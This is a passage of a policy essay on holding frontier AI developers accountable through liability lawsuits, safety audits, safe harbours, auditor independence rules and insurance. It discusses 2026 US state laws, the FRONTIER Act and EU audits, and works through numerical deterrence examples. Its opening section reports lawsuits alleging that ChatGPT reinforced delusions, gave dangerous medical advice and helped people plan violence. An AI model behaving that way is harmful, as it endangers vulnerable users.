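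These payments came too late to prevent the harm the jury found. Either Meta didn't expect them when it designed its products, or it thought the products were worth the risk. Other companies now know that such cases can succeed, so liability may deter them more than it deterred Meta.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The states say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Many of the claims resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and keeps adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

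Families have brought many more cases, and by December 1 a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that it was still unclear whether the law could hold a frontier developer responsible for these deaths. A federal judge had refused in April to dismiss a case about a murder-suicide, but he decided only that it could continue alongside a related case in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

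OpenAI can probably afford the damages in any one of these family cases, so the cases mainly test how easily a developer can escape liability. In the case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In cases about a mass shooting in Canada, it denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

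The legal defence that matters most for catastrophic risk may be the one OpenAI raised over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The same argument could apply to a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon. If courts accept this defence broadly, the chance of liability for such an attack could be far below 40%, and damages would do almost nothing to deter carelessness about such attacks.

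It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits have already made OpenAI more careful. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The Raines had sued a year earlier, but OpenAI was also under pressure from governments and the press, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

Some of the plaintiffs want courts to restrict OpenAI as well as award money. The states have asked courts to stop it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, wants OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified that it is safe (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*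 (2026)). A court that granted either request would be using a lawsuit about past harm to impose a check on future harm, which in the Habib case would be much like an audit.

### The economic case for using both

In Shavell's model, combining damages with a rule set in advance is usually better than using either alone. The rule makes every firm take some basic care, and the threat of damages makes the more dangerous firms take more. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which spares the safer firms unnecessary expense.

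In his numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires each firm to spend about $86 on care. If firms are also liable for harm, with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and nearly all firms choose to spend more than that. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86 and liability adds nothing.

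The AI developer takes account of only 8% of the harm it might cause ($4 billion of $50 billion), a smaller share than any firm in Shavell's example. The most dangerous firm in his weakest case takes account of 30%. The model therefore suggests that, for catastrophic risks, a good rule would work as well alone as it would with liability.

However, Shavell's regulator can stop a firm that doesn't meet the standard, whereas an AI auditor will often miss a failure. Even weak liability then helps, because it lowers the detection rate the auditor needs from 50% to 40%. Damages are also much more useful for the smaller harms the same developer might cause. A developer that could pay for a $1 billion accident needs less checking on that risk, so auditors could spend more of their limited time on harms that liability alone can't deter.

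Audits and lawsuits can also strengthen each other. Suppose a developer releases its model after failing an audit, and the auditor's report would raise the chance of being held liable for a disaster from 40% to 80%. The developer's expected damages rise from $40 million to $80 million, so failing the audit costs it $40 million even if no customer or regulator reacts. That is a fifth of the $200 million consequence in the example. The added liability also gives developers a reason to avoid audits or keep the findings out of writing, so the effect is more reliable when audits are compulsory.

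The American nuclear industry has combined liability with strict safety rules since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act made nuclear companies buy insurance but capped their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested this arrangement as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as they can. In the worked example, a $5 billion cap would halve what the safety work saves the developer, and the auditor would need a detection rate above 45% instead of 40%.

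Shavell observes that a company that has met the safety rules can generally still be held liable for harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that such a company should sometimes pay less or nothing, because courts make mistakes and the fear of those mistakes discourages useful activity. Their argument is stronger for harms that courts already punish fully than for catastrophes. The developer in the example expects to pay little for a catastrophe, so a discount for passing an audit would further weaken liability's already small deterrent effect.

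## Who chooses the auditor under the new laws, and does passing reduce liability?

Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. These laws generally let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Only Illinois requires frontier developers to have an audit. In California and Connecticut, an audit can help a developer in court but doesn't protect it completely. The table compares the Illinois and California laws with the European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms, which began earlier.

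| | Illinois | California | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every year |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The platform |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The platform, but the fee can't depend on the result |
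| What does independence mean? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no operational dependence on the client | No related consulting for a year before or after, and a limit of ten years with one client |
| What does a pass do? | The act gives victims no new right to sue, whatever the result | A court can consider the audit | The platform can still face fines |

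### Compulsory audits in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety obligations on large AI developers, and the first to add a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how the developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

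The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep the risk low. A developer could therefore write an undemanding framework, follow it carefully and pass.

Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make back-checks harder, because a second auditor would have less of the first auditor's evidence to compare with its own.

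Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This makes audit shopping harder, because a developer can't keep a bad report private. But the duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, so if it dismisses an auditor who seems likely to fail it before then, there may be no report to publish.

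The act's independence rule would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. The rule also leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because an auditor that reports a failure could lose next year's contract.

The state can impose civil penalties for violations, but the act gives victims no right to sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A published report of a failure might still help someone suing the developer for ordinary negligence.

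### Licensed auditors and voluntary audits in California

California has regulated AI auditors but has not yet required audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes several bills that would have required AI companies to hire independent auditors. An early version of SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, included this requirement, but the final version did not. None of these audit requirements had become law by July 2026.

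Technology trade groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to create such a framework.

One of the new laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A test that only measures a model's abilities may not count as such an audit. The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register, and members of the public can report misconduct.

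Mondaq reports that auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the legislature weakened this safeguard, and the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. A developer could still hire a lenient auditor soon after the audit, and the hope of such a job gives the auditor another reason to be lenient.

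The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it must reach its conclusions free from that company's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

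No company has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but not on the results of individual audits. A developer could therefore hire three IVOs and publicise only the best result. The other two reports might come out in a lawsuit, because the victim's lawyers could request them, but customers couldn't demand them.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether California should place independent auditors inside AI companies.

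The experts' November 18 recommendations went further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to require independent testing, license auditors, and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They also want the state to consider assigning auditors itself. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

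Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel's suggestion departs from the regulatory markets she and Jack Clark proposed earlier, in which companies choose their own auditor.

The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This assumes that developers will keep paying for audits even if the state assigns the auditors. A percentage surcharge would add the most to the cost of the most thorough audits, which seems like the wrong thing to tax. These recommendations are not law, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7.

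California has also considered compulsory audits for a narrower group of products. As they stood in July 2026, SB 1119 and its companion bill AB 2023 would have required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to be audited yearly for compliance with child-safety rules. The attorney general would have set professional standards for the auditors and could have passed audit information to prosecutors. By September 18, Newsom had signed a law on children's use of these chatbots, known as Adam's Law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists crisis protocols and parental controls among the law's requirements but doesn't mention audits.

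### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Connecticut's law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Five approved auditors could create some competition, but a careless developer would need only one of them to be lenient.

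Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a Commerce Department official would license IVOs, and every "very large" frontier developer would have to retain one. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* says that category would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

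This bill would require more of auditors than the Illinois act does. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer couldn't pass merely by following a weak plan. King praises this approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because it avoids writing technical standards into law that could soon be outdated. But it also leaves much to the IVO's judgment, and AI Frontiers notes that developers would typically select and pay the IVO. Being paid by the developer is a bigger problem when standards are vague, because an auditor can defend a generous judgment more easily than a false measurement.

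The bill also sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the maximum penalty applied to a careless release worth $50 million to the developer, it would have to run for more than 50 days to deter the release, even if the government was certain to discover the violation. If the chance of discovery was one in two, it would have to run for more than 100 days.

The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. That would probably have blocked California's plan to require audits. Trahan has since revised the bill. In December 2026, Transformer reported that the new version wouldn't override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress has not passed either version.

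An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have shielded the IVOs themselves from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse to audit a frontier developer, because a single missed danger could lead to claims far larger than its assets. But the shield would also make leniency less risky. If an auditor gains 100 from leniency and loses 1,000 if exposed, leniency is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 10%. If 400 of that loss would come from lawsuits, a shield cuts the loss to 600 and raises the threshold to about 17%. A cap on damages, or a shield that excludes reckless audits, would reduce this problem.

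### Compulsory audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The audit checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content.

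The platforms choose their auditors, but the independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to what it audits in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the audit isn't fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report.

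The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whatever its auditor concluded. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits didn't prompt it. The system is valuable for deterrence because a regulator with its own investigators can contradict a lenient auditor.

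The EU's AI Act has no equivalent yearly audit for general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most powerful ones have to evaluate and red-team them. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when developers can't find a qualified one. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator in these cases, this power is a useful check on the evaluators that developers do choose.

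### From a legal presumption to a piece of evidence

A safe harbour is legal protection that a company earns by meeting a condition, such as passing an audit. The strongest form is full immunity, under which victims can't win damages even if they prove the developer was careless. A rebuttable presumption of due care is weaker, because the court assumes the developer took reasonable care only until the victim shows that it didn't. An audit can also serve only as evidence, which a judge or jury weighs along with the other evidence.

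In an American negligence case, the victim normally has to prove that the developer was careless. A presumption that the developer was careful therefore adds protection mainly if courts require stronger proof than usual to overturn it. It doesn't help the developer under strict liability, where the developer is liable however careful it was.

California's SB 813 at first made certification grounds for presuming that a developer took reasonable care, but ended up treating it only as evidence. Under an early version, courts would have applied the presumption in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the developer's model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The model had to hold the certificate at the time of the injury. This condition was sensible because the private body could end the protection by withdrawing the certificate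 if the developer changed the model or relaxed its safeguards.

The legislature removed this presumption from SB 813 and passed the rest in a much altered form. AI Frontiers, which described the presumption as a shield from liability, incorrectly reported that the bill had failed. In July 2026, in response to comments from interested groups, a committee added a much weaker clause, which became part of the law. When somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

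Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to performing an audit, not passing one, so an audit could also count against the developer. AB 1405 requires audit reports to list remedies for any problems the auditor found. If a developer ignored a remedy and the problem later hurt someone, the report would be strong evidence that the developer had known about the problem.

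### How protection changes the incentives

These differences matter for the developer from the discussion of liability, which has $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. Safety work costing $100 million would halve that chance. Under negligence, a careless developer has a 40% chance of having to pay if the disaster happens, so the work saves it $40 million in expected damages.

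Passing an audit lowers the 40% chance to 30% if the result counts only as evidence, to 20% if it creates a presumption, and to zero if it grants immunity. The table shows how much the safety work saves the developer in damages under each rule. It assumes that a careful developer always passes and that a careless one that fails releases its model anyway.

| What a pass does in court | Auditor catches 5% of careless developers | Catches 20% | Catches 50% | Catches 80% |
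|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Counts as evidence | $30.5 million | $32 million | $35 million | $38 million |
| Creates a presumption | $21 million | $24 million | $30 million | $36 million |
| Gives immunity | $2 million | $8 million | $20 million | $32 million |

Immunity barely weakens the deterrent effect of liability if the auditor is very good, but removes nearly all of it if the auditor is lenient. It also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a careless developer, who saves $30 million in expected damages by choosing the auditor that catches 5% over the one that catches 80%. The saving is $15 million under a presumption and $7.5 million if the audit is only evidence. Even the smallest saving is more than ten times the likely fee for a limited audit, so a developer could easily afford to reward an auditor for being lenient.

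Treating an audit result only as evidence can even strengthen deterrence if a failure counts against the developer and a pass counts in its favor. Suppose a pass lowers the chance of liability from 40% to 30%, but a failure raises it to 80%. The safety work then saves the developer more than the original $40 million whenever the auditor catches more than one in five careless developers. At a detection rate of 50%, it saves $55 million. Victims would need to obtain the failing report, so this would work best if publication were compulsory.

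An audit used as evidence can be strong or weak, whereas immunity would be the same whichever licensed auditor a developer chose. The victim's lawyer can point out, for example, that the auditor spent four days on the audit and never saw the internal models. A thorough audit is therefore worth more to a careful developer than a superficial one, which gives auditors some reason to compete on quality.

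### The case for a safe harbour

The policy writer Dean Ball and Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, are among the best-known supporters of private verification. AI Frontiers reports that Ball compares the idea to bank supervision and that Fathom turned it into model legislation. In Ball's version, joining is voluntary, and developers that join are protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models.

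Supporters argue that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules can't keep up. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and can update their standards quickly. Fathom similarly welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to close the growing gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to keep them in check.

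Legal protection gives developers a reason to submit to these standards before any government can force them to. It also makes the law more predictable, because a recognised standard sets out in advance what a developer has to do. Without that protection, a developer may learn what counted as reasonable care only after an accident, from a jury that knows how things turned out.

Predictability matters most to a careful developer that fears an unfair verdict. Suppose courts would wrongly hold the careful developer in the example liable 10% of the time after a disaster. It has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster and can pay $10 billion, so immunity would save it an average of $5 million. A careless developer would save an average of $38 million with the auditor that has a 5% detection rate, or $8 million with the one that has an 80% rate. Immunity is therefore worth more to careless developers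 than to careful ones unless auditors are very strict.

The main objection in the AI Frontiers essay is that developers would choose and pay the people who decide whether they deserve protection. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that California, Connecticut and Ohio were each creating their own system, and that developers might face conflicting standards without any clear gain in safety. A developer that operates nationally might also look for the state whose auditors are easiest to satisfy, although a certificate from one state wouldn't necessarily help it in another state's courts.

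Even if every auditor is honest, a voluntary safe harbour also can't save a developer more than it expects to pay in damages. The careless developer in the example expects to pay $40 million, so even complete immunity wouldn't persuade it to do $100 million of safety work. A compulsory audit could persuade it without offering immunity, if failing the audit cost the developer enough on top of those damages.

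Protection from liability is much more attractive to developers for everyday harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because lawsuits are frequent and developers can afford to pay damages. A safe harbour might well lead many developers to seek audits for these harms. But liability deters these harms best, so granting immunity for them would give up the most deterrence.

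## Which ways of choosing and paying auditors would give them reason to find failures?

Under most of the new laws, developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers or large customers, pools of money run by regulators, and levies on the whole industry. They don't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of the best evidence comes from Gujarat, but the reform there changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors all at once.

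| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who loses if the auditor misses a failure | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The auditor, if the fund stops using it | The fund needs the developers' contributions |
| Government institute | Officials | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials, politically | The government may want the industry to grow |
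| Donor-funded nonprofit | The nonprofit, if the developer lets it in | Donors | The nonprofit's reputation | Donors have their own views on AI |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator | The regulator | Usually the developer | The auditor, if the regulator stops assigning it work | Developers may lobby the regulator |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the limit |

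Most of these arrangements remove a reason to be lenient without giving the auditor a reason to search thoroughly. An auditor on a guaranteed salary can report a failure without fear of losing pay, but it can also do a superficial job. Only the insurer automatically loses money when an audit misses a failure, so under the other arrangements somebody has to check the auditor's work.

### A fund that all developers pay into

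In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which came to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the largest developers. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set entry requirements for auditors, and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Auditors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

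Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million, which should be plenty even for demanding audits.

Under the fund, a developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another contract. But if contributions are voluntary, developers could still put pressure on the fund's managers. A developer that left after a harsh report would take a fifth of the budget with it, and the managers might assign their strictest auditors elsewhere to avoid that. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Developers would still share an interest in lax entry requirements for auditors, so they shouldn't control the fund's board.

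Miles Brundage has also suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Gujarat now uses roughly this rule for its pollution audits. The rule needs no central fund, but someone other than the developer still has to set the fee. Otherwise, a developer could offer more to an auditor it expects to be lenient.

### Public money and donations

The UK's AISI shows that a government can fund evaluation on a larger scale than most nonprofits can. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that it has over twice as many people as METR. It doesn't need developers' fees, and its staff can work on dangers that no customer would pay to investigate.

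However, a government has reason not to embarrass AI companies if it hopes they will build data centres in its country, or if its armed forces use their models. A later government can also cut the budget. Brundage and colleagues also worry about political capture. They would let several governments appoint and remove board members of the body that oversees auditors, so that no single government could control it.

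Donations let auditors work without money from developers or governments. They also suit the development of new methods that no client would order. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits several years of support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for software that lets outsiders test a model without showing the developer their questions. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

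Donors also can't easily tell whether a group they fund missed something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the auditors themselves, such as tests of whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This may be a better use of donations than paying for routine audits, since few auditors will pay to have their own mistakes found.

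### Auditors that a regulator assigns

Italy used to let mayors choose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts, then switched to random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The improvement lasted, and it was largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture before the reform. This adds to the evidence from Gujarat because the Italian reform mainly changed how auditors were chosen.

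The Italian reform also worked better where the auditors had more expertise. In AI, random assignment could give a biological weapons audit to a firm that mainly knows cybersecurity. Suppose one auditor would find a failure 60% of the time and two others would find it 30% of the time. A careless developer would choose one of the weaker two. Random assignment would raise the chance of detection only to 40% on average, while a regulator that knew which auditor was best could raise it to 60%. Random assignment therefore works best among auditors who have shown that they can do the specific job.

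South Korea has a longer history of assigning auditors to companies. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* studied the years 1994 to 2002, when a regulator could assign an auditor if it doubted a company's accounts or its auditor's independence. Investors reacted more favourably to reported profits if an assigned auditor had checked them. They reacted to reported losses in much the same way whether or not the auditor was assigned, presumably because few people suspect a company of inventing a loss.

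In 2019 Korea began applying assignment more widely. A company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Studies of this rule disagree:

- Kim and Kim found that it was associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure was how far companies smoothed out their profits from year to year.
- *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a Korean study of listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed an auditor. It rose only where the previous auditor had served for six years or more.

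The second result makes sense if a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the business. Replacing an auditor after two years would then lose knowledge and gain little independence, while replacing one after ten may be worthwhile. A new auditor of a frontier AI developer would presumably also need time to learn how its internal systems work, so very frequent rotation could make AI audits worse.

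Some of the benefit may come before the new auditor arrives. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported on companies that were due to get an auditor chosen by the regulator in 2020. Their discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better, fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019. Companies argued that this showed the value of replacing auditors, not of letting the regulator choose them.

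They may be partly right. An auditor who knows that a new auditor will soon check the same books has a good reason to be careful, much as Gujarat's auditors did once they expected back-checks. But if the company picks the new auditor, it can pick a lenient one, which is harder to do when someone else assigns the auditor.

None of these Korean studies is an experiment, and other accounting reforms took effect at about the same time. Companies also resisted having auditors assigned to them. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"*, a task force was reviewing the system four years after the reform. AI developers would probably lobby against assigned auditors too, so a regulator would need firm legal powers to keep the rule in place.

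### Making an insurer pay for missed failures

An insurer has a direct reason to find failures, because it pays when they cause harm. In the AI Frontiers essay, Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or contract the work out to an independent evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money on a false pass.

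Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires. US car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. Under Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe.

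LawAI, a research institute, adds that an insurer can have a wider interest in safety than any one of its clients. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for research that makes all their models safer.

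Competition discourages insurers from paying for this research, since rivals could use the results for free. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) predicts that this problem will disappear for catastrophic AI risks, because insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money to cover them. But a developer would then deal with one pool instead of several insurers competing to judge its risks accurately.

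#### What insurers can see

Insurance can also make developers less careful. The developer in the discussion of liability has a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster and a 40% chance of being held liable for it. Safety work that halves the risk costs it $100 million and saves it $20 million in expected damages. If an insurer takes over those damages and charges the same premium whether or not the developer does the work, the work saves the developer nothing. To keep that incentive, the insurer has to be able to tell how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly.

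At the moment, insurers mostly can't assess their clients' AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market that found insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business. Insurers also can't examine the most capable models themselves, because access is restricted. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the report and has an interest in the conclusion that insurers need independent verifiers, but the survey supports that conclusion.

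Some insurers have started to buy this information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers AI agents only if they are certified against its own standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. Weil expects insurers to charge extra whenever a developer's systems are hard to assess. This would give developers a financial reason, which they mostly lack today, to let evaluators examine their systems.

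Cyber insurers, though, competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. Insurers arguably also helped to finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS blames a lack of shared data on past incidents and of tools for checking clients' security. Those explanations are plausible, but insurers had about 20 years to solve both problems, and frontier AI is changing much faster.

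#### What insurers can cover

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. An insurer that covered the developer in the example up to that amount would save 0.5% × 40% × $300 million, or $600,000, if the developer did the safety work. It wouldn't offer a discount of more than $600,000 for work that costs $100 million, and it wouldn't spend much on checking whether the developer had done it. The policy would have to cover the full $50 billion for the insurer's saving to match the cost of the work.

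Insurers seem to have more reason to require testing for smaller harms. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm, and $3 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The insurer's expected payouts would fall by 5% × 40% × $200 million, or $4 million. This is more than the testing costs, so the insurer could profitably require it.

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI, however. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurance groups filed to exclude it from their policies in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI insurers typically offer at most $25 million to $50 million per client. One reason is that a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, while insurers normally rely on most clients not having an accident in the same year. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine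 Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday harms.

A legal mandate to carry insurance would create demand for larger policies, but it would need careful wording. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered "captives", subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself. If a captive satisfied the mandate, no outsider would have money at stake, so nobody new would have a reason to check the developer.

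Weil accepts that insurers won't price the most extreme risks properly, since a catastrophe would bankrupt them too. He argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and monitoring of agents, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, because it exposed containment failures that could matter much more with a more dangerous model. But an insurer will demand only precautions that pay for themselves through smaller claims, and the $100 million of safety work in the example doesn't.

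#### Who could cover the rest?

Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give rivals a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology. Five developers with $10 billion each could together pay for a $50 billion disaster. The developer that caused it would lose no more than $10 billion, so any extra deterrence would have to come from the other four. They could deter it only if they could see what it was doing, but developers guard their secrets most closely from each other.

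Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the part of the risk that private insurers can't cover, and charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run based on its computing power. If the fee depended on computing power alone, it would discourage large training runs without rewarding developers for making them safer. Basing the fee on an audit as well could reward safety, but only to the extent that the audit measured it accurately.

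Developers could also issue catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments, and lose the money if a defined catastrophe happens. The money is therefore available even if the developer goes bankrupt. Investors would want to know how likely they were to lose their money, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for the audit, a problem that investor-paid rating agencies also have.

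### Should auditors be liable for bad audits?

The law could let victims sue an auditor whose negligent report contributed to their losses. Weil argues that insurers that verify AI developers should publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, so that they could lose money even on risks their policies don't cover.

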